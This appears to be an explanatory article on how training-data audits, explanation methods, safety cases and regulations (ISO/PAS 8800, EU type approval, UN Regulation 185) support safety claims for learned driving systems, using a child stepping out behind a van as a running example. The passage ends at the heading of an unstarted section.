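# Training-data audits and explanation methods as safety evidence for learned driving systems

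## What has to be shown before a learned driving system is judged safe?

A learned driving system uses neural networks trained on data for some or all of its perception and planning. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. An engineer who wants to know whether conventional software brakes for pedestrians can look up the rule that makes it brake, but a network contains no such rule in readable form. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with millions of parameters learned from large bodies of data, whose outputs people cannot interpret because the networks are so large and abstract.

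Evidence that such a car is safe therefore has to come from sources other than its code. The manufacturer can drive the car and count what goes wrong. It can commission a data audit, which is a documented check of the training data against stated requirements for content, labels, balance and origin. It can also apply explanation methods, which try to show why a network detected an object or chose a manoeuvre.

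Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h down a residential street at night when a child steps out from behind a parked van 7.5 metres ahead. If the car starts to brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared, 0.3 seconds after the child comes into view, it stops just short of the child. If detection takes 0.2 seconds longer, the car hits the child at about 17 km/h.

Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian* lists a child running from behind parked vehicles among the European crash-test programme's standard tests of automatic emergency braking. Something similar happened in daylight in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old who had got out of a car in a stopped queue and crossed quickly in front of it (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with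 Student Pedestrian*, 2026). She reported minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's statement that the car detected her and braked to under 6 mph before impact. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, still opened an inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). That question also covers how the car was driving in the seconds before the child was visible, including its speed.

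### Three designs and where each can be inspected

The oldest design splits driving into stages, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists as perception, localization, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into objects, lanes and signals. Localization works out where the car is. The planner chooses a path and speed, and control carries them out through steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers build and tune these parts separately, so the parts exchange readable data, typically a list of objects with positions and speeds. An investigator can check whether the child was on that list and when she first appeared. If she appeared in time, the investigator next examines the planner. If the detector missed her, the investigator cannot tell from the list why, since the detector is usually a network itself. According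 to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), perception errors in this design also grow as they pass down the chain, and hand-written interfaces and rules cope badly with complex or unusual scenes.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network, or several trained together, that goes from sensor data to a trajectory. The trajectory is the car's planned path over the next few seconds, which Hu and colleagues write as a set of points

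$$a_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

where $t$ is the present moment, $\Phi$ is the number of future steps and each pair is a position on the ground. An investigator can see the camera images that went in and the points that came out. In between lie internal numbers without names. Some end-to-end models still produce a list of detected objects along the way, and this helps, but the planning layers may draw on other information that never reaches the list. Hu and colleagues say that these models largely behave as black boxes and stay fragile in scenes that are scarce in their training data.

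The newest of the designs is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. At its core is a vision-language model, a network trained to handle images and text together. Hu and colleagues reduce the design to

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

Here $x$ stands for the inputs (images, route instructions, the car's own speed and steering), $F$ is the vision-language model, and $H$ is an "action head" that converts the model's internal representation into a trajectory. The head can write the trajectory as text tokens, calculate its points as numbers, pick from a set of candidate paths, or start from random noise and refine it into a path step by step. Among the recent systems listed in *ExploreVLA* (2026), EMMA does detection and planning inside one vision-language model, AutoVLA generates its reasoning and trajectory in a single sequence, and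 Alpamayo-R1 couples a written chain of causes to trajectory prediction.

Other designers separate the language model from the part that steers. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark for VLAs, describes hybrids in which the language model gives occasional driving suggestions to an end-to-end network. Hu and colleagues call this separated design a dual system, in which the language model reasons slowly while a faster planner computes the trajectory and can enforce physical and safety limits. An investigator can then read the guidance passed between the two.

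A VLA may make little use of the reasons it writes when it produces a trajectory, even if it writes the reasons first. The head $H$ works from the model's internal representation, and the formula does not require the trajectory to depend on the written sentence. This gives some reason for caution about Hu and colleagues' presentation of VLAs as more interpretable than their predecessors, even though the text makes a VLA look like the easiest design to inspect.

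### What a network takes from its data

Training starts from examples. For a detector, an example is an image together with boxes that people or software have drawn around the objects in it. For an end-to-end model that learns by imitation, it is a stretch of sensor data together with the path a human driver took. The training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average error over all $N$ examples small:

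$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The network's answer to input $x_i$ is $f_\theta(x_i)$, the recorded right answer is $y_i$, and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are.

Training minimizes the average error across all images, so rare scenes have little effect on the result. If 20 images in a million show a half-hidden child at night, a network can get all 20 wrong and the average will hardly change. Developers can give rare scenes extra weight, but only if they know which scenes are rare. The network can also learn any pattern that lowers the error, including a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it, and so fails elsewhere. If nearly every pedestrian recorded at night was standing under a street lamp, a patch of lit pavement becomes a useful sign of a pedestrian, and a network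 that relies on it may miss a child standing between two lamps.

Developers divide their recordings into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, and the validation set to choose among versions of the network and decide when to stop training. The chosen version's validation score is partly due to luck, so developers use a test set, which plays no part in these choices, to estimate how well the finished network does on new examples.

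The estimate is only as reliable as the separation between the training and test sets. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so a developer who splits them at random ends up testing the network on scenes nearly the same as those it was trained on. Assigning each drive or district entirely to one set avoids this, but it doesn't help when all the recordings share a gap. If the fleet never drove at night, the test set contains no night driving. A test on recordings also differs from a driving test because the recorded child keeps walking as she did that day, whatever path the network proposes.

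### The operational design domain and the safety case

A claim that a car is safe has to state the conditions it covers. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speed, traffic) in which the system is meant to drive. The most widely used definition comes from SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation with an unlimited ODD at Level 5. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which means that they do all the driving but only within stated conditions. *Setting AI in context* (2022) quotes the SAE definition and objects that it leaves much room for interpretation, both about what belongs in an ODD and about how to argue that the description is complete. For example, an ODD that includes "urban streets at night" may or may not include a street where the lamps have failed.

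"Safe" needs a definition too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). It also separates dangers caused by a malfunction from dangers that arise when everything works as built but the function is inadequate, as in a missed detection. A learned driving system that overlooks the child has usually failed in the second way, with no broken part to find.

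Manufacturers bring their evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) sets out its parts: a claim, an argument, the evidence that supports it, and the context in which it all holds. The author of a safety case breaks the top claim down into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it directly, often as a diagram in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. For the running example, a branch might go like this:

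- **Claim:** the car detects a child emerging from behind a parked vehicle at night early enough to stop or to avoid serious injury.
- **Context:** lit residential streets, dry or wet, at no more than 30 km/h.
- **Argument:** the detector has learned from enough such scenes, it responds to the child herself, and the whole car performs as required when tested.
- **Evidence:** an audit report, the results of explanation methods, and records of driving tests.

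*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that the older practice of collecting the documents that standards require is no longer enough for automated driving, which also needs an argument showing how each piece of evidence contributes to safety. Regulators have moved in the same direction. The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation built around a safety case on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

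### One child, three questions

People easily confuse three questions about a learned driving system: whether the training data contained a given kind of scene, what the network responded to, and how often the car fails. They can then mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

Data audits examine what the training data contained, and they can start before anyone has trained a network. The auditor first has to define the scene in terms that can be counted, such as children at night, partly hidden by a vehicle, with labels that begin at the first frame in which any part of the child is visible. The wording affects what gets counted. The NTSB describes the Santa Monica child as crossing between vehicles stopped in a queue, whereas NHTSA describes her as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. A search of a dataset for parked vehicles would find that scene under NHTSA's description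 but miss it under the NTSB's. Even a careful count describes only the dataset, not what a network learned from it. A network may learn little from 500 such scenes, or it may handle them without any examples because it has learned about children by day and adults by night.

Explanation methods are used to examine what the network responded to. An attribution map marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, so a developer can see whether they lie on the child or on the pavement beside her. A counterfactual is a changed version of the scene. The detection should disappear when the developer removes the child but leaves the van, and it should remain when the developer moves her out of the lamplight. Such checks can expose a shortcut that a large and well-balanced dataset has failed to prevent. They provide little evidence about timing, however, and a car can still hit the child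 if its detector responds to the right pixels half a second late.

Driving tests, whether in simulation, on a track or on the road, measure how often a system fails. They test the whole car, including the brakes, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. They do not identify the cause of a failure, and their results apply only to the software version and conditions tested. Driving tests alone are also a slow way to establish safety, because the most dangerous situations are so rare that a fleet can drive enormous distances without encountering enough of them to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.

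### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince all its readers and still be wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They give the example of a component that learns from human-written explanations to generate text about a model's decisions. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

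A VLA can have the same problem. For example, the car might slow while the model writes that it is slowing for a child beside the van. If an engineer erases the child from the images and the car slows exactly as before, the child was not needed to make it slow. The van may have been enough. A safety reviewer who had read only the model's explanation would expect the car to slow for a child on an empty street, but would have no basis for expecting this.

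Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it reflects how the model works, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Improving users' performance at their task does not show this either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that supposedly explain themselves to the same standard, which bears directly on the claim that VLAs are more interpretable.

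Research on language models was slow to adopt the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found that most evaluations of models' self-explanations measured plausibility. The distinction is still in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and looks for such checks in interventions on the model.

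Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would find a strictly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies the model and so departs from it on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. In driving, the kinds of input can be parts of the operational design domain (ODD). A method might be faithful enough for adults in plain view by day but unreliable for a half-hidden child at night. The safety case could then cite it only for adults in those conditions.

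## What do standards and regulators ask of training data and explanations?

Standards bodies and governments both set conditions for what goes into a manufacturer's safety case. Companies follow standards by choice or because a customer's contract requires it, while laws determine whether a car may be sold or driven on public roads. As of late 2026, the most detailed expectations about training data are in the standards. The laws concentrate on how the finished car behaves and how its maker manages safety. Both offer little guidance on how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

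### Voluntary standards

For years the main safety standard for vehicle electronics was ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a short circuit in a brake controller. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures that occur without a broken part, such as missed detections. Engineers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. A child hidden behind a van is an identified scenario. If the car fails in it, the developer improves the car or narrows its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in) until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unidentified scenarios are harder to deal with because the developer has to search for them in simulation and on the road, and then argue that few dangerous ones are left.

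Under this scheme, a gap in the training data is one possible cause of dangerous behaviour, so developers have a reason to look for gaps but little help in recognising them. In their 2024 review, Kuznietsov and colleagues objected that the existing standards did not explicitly define acceptance criteria for AI-based functions or give specific guidance on designing them. They also found the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, a document about AI in road vehicles, unclear. ISO was still working on it at the time and published it later that year.

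PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to *Road vehicles*, the edition from the British standards body BSI, this PAS describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that its car poses no unreasonable risk. It deals mainly with machine learning and does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

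ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as something the developer engineers, with its own lifecycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) follows that lifecycle from collection through labelling and curation to maintenance. During the lifecycle, the developer analyses how flaws in the dataset could make the car dangerous, sets requirements to prevent this and checks that the dataset meets them. For the child behind the van, the developer might require night scenes in which a vehicle partly hides a child. Maintenance would include repeating the check when the fleet moves to a city with darker streets.

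The specification also lists properties that a dataset should have, including accuracy, completeness and representativeness, but these terms leave a lot open to interpretation. For example, a dataset can contain hardly any children running into the road at night precisely because it is representative of a city's traffic, where this rarely happens. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm regard the existing standards as high-level guidance and propose ways to turn the properties into measurable requirements.

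BSI notes that the document has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. This exclusion could matter for audits because developers now use such tools to label data. In the pipelines that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, networks outside the car label the objects, lanes and traffic lights in recorded drives, and the car's own network learns from those labels. If the labelling network tends to miss half-hidden children, the car's network learns to ignore them too.

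UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, lists what the safety case for an autonomous product has to address, including machine learning. The developer chooses the arguments and the pass criteria. The standard also calls for an assessor who is independent of the development team.

No public authority has to check that a company follows any of these documents. A manufacturer may assess itself or pay a certification company, and it need not publish the result. This arrangement lets specialists revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the developer of a new design does not have to wait for rules that fit it. But it also lets two companies claim to follow the same standard on very different evidence. The standards may still influence the law. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules, lists ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 among the literature that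 a United Nations working group on AI in vehicles is reviewing.

### Type approval in the European Union

Under the European system of type approval, a national authority examines a vehicle type, often with help from a testing company known as a technical service, and the manufacturer may sell cars of that type only once the authority has approved it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. According to a UK government memorandum on the regulation's implications for Northern Ireland, these rules cover the information a manufacturer must supply, the system's performance in different traffic scenarios, the testing, and the criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management system. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks.

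The manufacturer derives the scenarios from an analysis of the ODD, and the European Commission divides them into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. A child running out from behind a van is a critical scenario. The authority can find out whether the car stops for the child, but not what the detector responded to. The audit of the safety management system comes closer to the training data because it covers how the company develops its cars, but it examines the company's procedures. The data heading in the regulation's performance requirements covers what the car's event recorder has to store.

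In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment added provisions for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and removed limits on the number of vehicles that authorities could approve. Manufacturers can now produce cars with valet parking in large series, so more cars will soon depend on these rules.

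In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how Regulation 2022/1426 addresses systems that nobody can fully inspect. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three kinds of opacity in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skill to read them, and machine learning at scale produces workings that even experts cannot follow. He adds a fourth kind, the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a car interacts with an open physical environment.

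Eriksson finds that Europe has changed how it regulates cars in response. The operational design domain (ODD) limits where an automated car may drive, and scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of particular components. Regulators also rely more on road testing and on surveillance after sale, so testing continues after deployment. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about these cars, that regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the road, and that members of the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

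Whole-vehicle tests work equally well for a chain of modules, an end-to-end model and a VLA, and a persuasive but false explanation cannot affect the result. Their weakness is that they leave out many scenes. An authority can stage the child and the van under one street lamp, or ten, but has to infer how the vehicle would behave in other scenes. That inference fails if the network relies on a shortcut that holds on the test track but not elsewhere.

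Eriksson's objection about the public is harder to turn into a better rule, because a data audit and explanations would also leave uncertainty. But they could reduce how much is left to discover on the road.

### The AI Act's exception for vehicles

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets duties on training data and transparency, but Article 2(2) exempts AI systems in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from nearly all of the Act's duties. For high-risk systems that are not exempt, Article 10 requires providers to use training, validation and test sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for possible biases. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their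 output.

The duties can still affect cars indirectly, because the Act also amends the vehicle laws. It adds a clause to the law on two- and three-wheelers under which, when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The Act makes parallel changes to the laws on cars. Article 10 could therefore shape later type-approval rules, though the wording gives the Commission wide latitude. Until the Commission acts, no approval authority has to check a car's training set against Article 10.

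According to DEKRA (2025), a German testing company, manufacturers can validate driver-assistance systems through existing type approval, without an additional third-party assessment. This spares them two overlapping examinations and leaves the work to authorities that know vehicles. The case for this arrangement depends on type approval examining the same things as the AI Act would, which is doubtful for training data.

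### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum approved two texts on automated driving, but the vote did not by itself create binding law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the new rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the texts' different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and binds the parties that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and it serves as a template for national rules.

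Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

Under both texts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This coverage concerns testing, so a manufacturer could satisfy the auditor that it had tested the car in scenarios with partly hidden children at night without showing how many such examples the training data contained.

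According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global text set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no technology, but it did require a recorder that stores safety-related data for analysing events. Without thresholds, the same text can apply to every design, but each authority must decide how much evidence is enough. A British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation's advocacy director calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as final proof of the technology.

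Governments have doubted whether approval authorities can judge a learned system. In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany asked the forum to set up a working group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group* (2025), they did so because the authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI. A year later Sweden's representative said that the forum still needed to clarify how the authorities should assess such AI.

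By April 2026 the working group had listed risks at five stages of an AI system's life, including data management (GlobalAutoRegs). Canada then proposed adding bias, meaning systematic disparities in performance (GlobalAutoRegs). A detector that finds adults more reliably than children would fit that description. The group plans to submit a reference document to the forum in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). The document will be guidance, but when the forum set up the group, the EU's representative insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether countries also need binding requirements.

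The Netherlands made a more concrete proposal in October 2026. Alongside their safety management system, manufacturers would run an AI management system covering the data lifecycle, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, this would regulate AI through organisational processes, without product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update.

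Under such a system, an auditor would examine how a company handles its training data, including whether it has a procedure for finding gaps. This is useful, but a company can follow a good procedure and still have no examples of children at night in its data. Dropping re-approval is also risky, because evidence about the old version of a driving system may not hold for the new one.

An auditor also needs access to the data, which may belong to a supplier. The British government and its approval agency, the VCA, have considered whether suppliers could get a driving system approved separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their October 2026 paper lists independent audits among the possible benefits. The paper also lists the risks that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

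### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets much the same benchmark as the UN texts. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations, so any duty on training data or explanations would have to be set in those regulations.

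The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. Recent work on those standards has mostly aimed to remove obstacles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules in June 2026 to remove obsolete text, and that commenters had pointed to requirements for manual controls that may impede automated vehicles.

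In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN text, including possible conflicts with US standards and effects on innovation. NHTSA explains that each signatory to the 1998 agreement should start a process to bring some or all of the text into national law, and give written reasons if it finds it cannot.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include one on safety cases and one on data monitoring, capture, reporting and governance, but none has training data or explanations in its title. Companies must report incidents involving automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to renew this requirement in a streamlined form.

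Federal checks therefore come mostly after an incident, as with the inquiry into the Santa Monica collision. Developers can deploy improvements without waiting for approval, and the agency examines real incidents. But it is likely to learn of a gap in the training data only after the gap has contributed to an incident.

According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, China's national regulation is based on the draft global text but is more detailed, with further provisions.

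### Whether the law should require explanations

Existing legal duties to explain automated decisions were not written with cars in mind. Guidance from the University of York cites the "right to explanation" in EU data-protection law and a British government framework on automated decisions, and finds such rules too general because they do not specify what must be explained about a particular technology or to whom. For example, a passenger asking why the car has stopped needs a different explanation from an investigator asking why it failed to stop.

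Japan's October 2026 paper to the UN on end-to-end systems, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited visibility into decisions, difficulty in reproducing behaviour and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the working group on automated driving first agree on the issues, then discuss them, including possible requirements that apply only to end-to-end systems, and then amend the rules. The group's second phase runs until January 2029. Its draft terms of reference call for performance-based and technology-neutral proposals, and a rule for one design would be hard to reconcile with that.

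The need to find root causes is a strong reason to require explanations. After a car hits a child, the authority has to decide whether the rest of the fleet can keep driving. A recorder can show that the car braked too late, but it may not show whether the network was slow because of the child's size, the darkness or a nearby van. The authority needs to know the cause to determine which other streets are dangerous.

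However, developers could easily meet a duty to explain with unfaithful explanations. A vision-language-action model can write a fluent reason for every manoeuvre, and an authority with no agreed measure of faithfulness would have little basis for rejecting it. A strict duty could also keep a system off the road because it is harder to explain than its rivals, even if it drives better.

A regulator could instead ask for counterfactual tests, in which the manufacturer edits a recorded scene and reports how each edit changed the trajectory. Such a rule could apply to every design and would not require anyone to interpret the network's internal numbers. The manufacturer would still have to show that the network responds to edited images the same way as it does to real ones.

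## How is a training set audited for coverage?

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for complete and representative data but leaves developers to decide what to count. A coverage audit starts with that decision. The auditor describes the operational design domain (ODD) as a list of attributes with values, works out which gaps in the data could lead to harm, and writes requirements that a dataset can pass or fail. People or software then label every scene with the attributes, the auditor counts the labelled scenes, and the developer collects or synthesises the missing data. After any later change to the car, the data or the ODD, the auditor repeats the affected stages.

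In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes a similar procedure in five steps, from a plain-language description of the ODD to an adapted dataset. The procedure links each scenario in the ODD to the recordings that show it, and the links can be followed in both directions. An auditor can look up every example of a child emerging from behind a van, or start from one recording and find out why it is needed in the dataset. The proposal is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and tests on public driving datasets are still to come.

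### Describing the ODD as attributes

A very small description of the ODD might have five attributes:

- weather: clear, rain, snow or fog
- light: day, dusk or night
- road type: residential street, main road, junction or car park
- pedestrian's age: child, adult or older adult
- occlusion, meaning how much of the pedestrian something else hides: none, partial or heavy

Real lists are much longer. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a Volkswagen-led study, uses a list of 232 concepts, which the researchers built by adding their own to those in the international standard ISO 34503. The list includes 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 kinds of weather and 42 conditions that can cause trouble, such as a sign that is hard to read. It leaves out pedestrians and vehicles because the researchers thought existing detectors already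 find them well.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) points out that an auditor has to divide continuous attributes into a finite set of values before counting anything. These divisions can hide a gap. If "heavy" occlusion means that more than half of the pedestrian is out of sight, a child who is 55% hidden and one who is 95% hidden count as the same case, though the second is far harder to detect.

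A coverage audit can only find gaps among the attributes it counts, so it misses any attribute that nobody listed. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) audited test images for a network that marks railway track. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels on their list, or 99.7%. The weather labels covered sun, rain and cloud but not fog, so this figure did not measure coverage of fog. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to the test images, the network's mean intersection over union, which measures how closely the areas it marks overlap the true ones, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The size of the fall depends on how thick they made the fog, and real fog may look different.

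### Finding the gaps that could cause harm

Every dataset has many gaps, most of which don't matter. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established safety analysis methods for finding the ones that do.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. A team working on pedestrians at night would ask what could happen if the data had no children, fewer children than adults, or labels that were wrong about where a child's body ends. The technique can also reveal missing attributes. Sahu and Carlan describe a version for computer vision that combines guide words with physical quantities, so that "more" and "light intensity" lead the team to consider overexposed objects. Similarly, "less" and "visibility" would lead it to consider fog.

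Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. For example, a car hits a child because it brakes late, it brakes late because the detector finds her late, and the detector may find her late because it was trained on too few examples of half-hidden children. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with each thing that can go wrong in producing the data, such as an annotation tool dropping small boxes, and traces its effect on the car.

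System-theoretic process analysis examines decisions and how they interact, including decisions in the training process. For example, if the fleet uploads only clips in which a driver braked hard, the training set will have no clips of children whom drivers noticed early and avoided without braking hard, even if no tool malfunctions and every label is correct.

All four methods depend on the people who use them. Abbaspour and colleagues note that HAZOP takes a lot of labour and expert judgement, that a fault tree can be built only after someone has named the hazard, and that failure mode analysis can miss failures caused by two flaws together. System-theoretic analysis tends to produce more scenarios than a team can easily rank.

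One way to rank combinations of conditions is by how often they occur. In practice the auditor has to count the combinations themselves, because multiplying the frequencies of the individual conditions works only if the conditions are independent. If a tenth of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, a twentieth involve a child and a fiftieth involve heavy occlusion, multiplying gives one encounter in 10,000 with all three. But most children are indoors late at night, and parked cars crowd the streets around a school just when children are arriving. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) makes the same objection about triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off a failure in a given scenario. An argument that relies on how rarely a scenario occurs has to allow for the dependence between the scenario and its triggering conditions.

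### Four properties to write requirements about

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say in *Sufficiency of training data* that a safety argument needs a dataset that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

Training data is relevant if it matches the place where the car will drive. German road signs, for example, are irrelevant to a system meant for British roads. German data showing a child stepping off the near pavement from behind a parked van is another example, because the child comes from the driver's right in Germany but from the left in Britain, where cars drive on the left.

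A training set is complete if it contains suitable distributions and combinations of features across the intended domain. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of animal pictures in which the kind of animal correlates with the background, so a model may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. By this definition, a dataset with thousands of pedestrians at night is incomplete if nearly all of them stand under street lamps.

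Balance concerns the proportions within the dataset, regardless of the proportions in real traffic. If one in twenty pedestrians in traffic is a child, a developer may still want a third of those in the training set to be children. The network will then overestimate how common children are and may mistake more short adults for them, but this hardly matters if the car brakes for both.

Accuracy covers errors in sensors, labels and the software that processes recordings. If a child isn't boxed until she is half visible, the labels are inaccurate, even if every later box is perfect. These errors also distort the audit, because the auditor counts labels.

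A usable requirement expresses these properties as numbers. For example, a test set might have to contain at least 300 separate encounters with a heavily occluded child at night, from at least 50 streets in the country of use, with labels that begin at the first frame in which any part of the child is visible. Anyone can check whether a dataset meets this requirement, but that check doesn't establish whether 300 is the right number.

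### The numbers in Qualcomm's worked case

Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road or pedestrian. One of their requirements is that the training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. They test this requirement on invented datasets. A set of 11,000 annotated images passes, but a set of 9,000 fails, as does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated.

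The last test is useful because it would catch a fault in which annotators had missed 1,500 images. But the case gives no reason for setting the minimum at 10,000. Abbaspour and colleagues say that reviewers should make sure the volume is statistically adequate for the ODD, but they give no calculation that a reviewer could check.

A simple calculation suggests that it can be far too low. Suppose again that 20 images in a million show a half-hidden child at night. In 10,000 images drawn at random, the expected number is 0.2, and the probability of having none at all is

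$$(1 - 0.00002)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.82$$

So a dataset that met the requirement would have more than an 80% chance of containing no examples of the child. The developer would need about 150,000 random images for a 95% chance of at least one example.

How to justify the number of examples depends on whether they are used for testing or training. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all $n$ independent test examples, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate in such scenes is below about $3/n$, so 300 examples without a miss support a claim of less than 1%. No such formula exists for a training set, because the number needed depends on the network and on what it has learned from other scenes. The developer can instead train on 100, 200 and then 400 examples and see where the miss rate stops falling.

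The case also contains a 70% threshold, which limits occlusion rather than setting the share of the ODD that the data must cover. The dataset must include annotated pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden, and an example that is 70.1% hidden fails. Abbaspour and colleagues test values just above and just below the limit to check whether the software applies it correctly, but they do not derive the limit from a hazard.

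Excluding pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden may be reasonable, because annotators find it hard to outline them reliably. But the limit leaves out some of the most dangerous cases. It makes little difference for a child who runs out from behind a van, because she is that hidden for less than a tenth of a second. A child who leans out to look for traffic, though, may stay that hidden for several seconds, and a careful driver who noticed her would slow down. A dataset could meet this requirement with no such child in it, or even with every pedestrian in plain view.

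Abbaspour and colleagues therefore set both numbers in the case without justifying them. They do present the numbers as illustrations of how to test a requirement, and the framework asks developers to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement for the car. If they had traced the 70% this way, they would have had to say what the car should do about the child who leans out.

### Labelling the scenes

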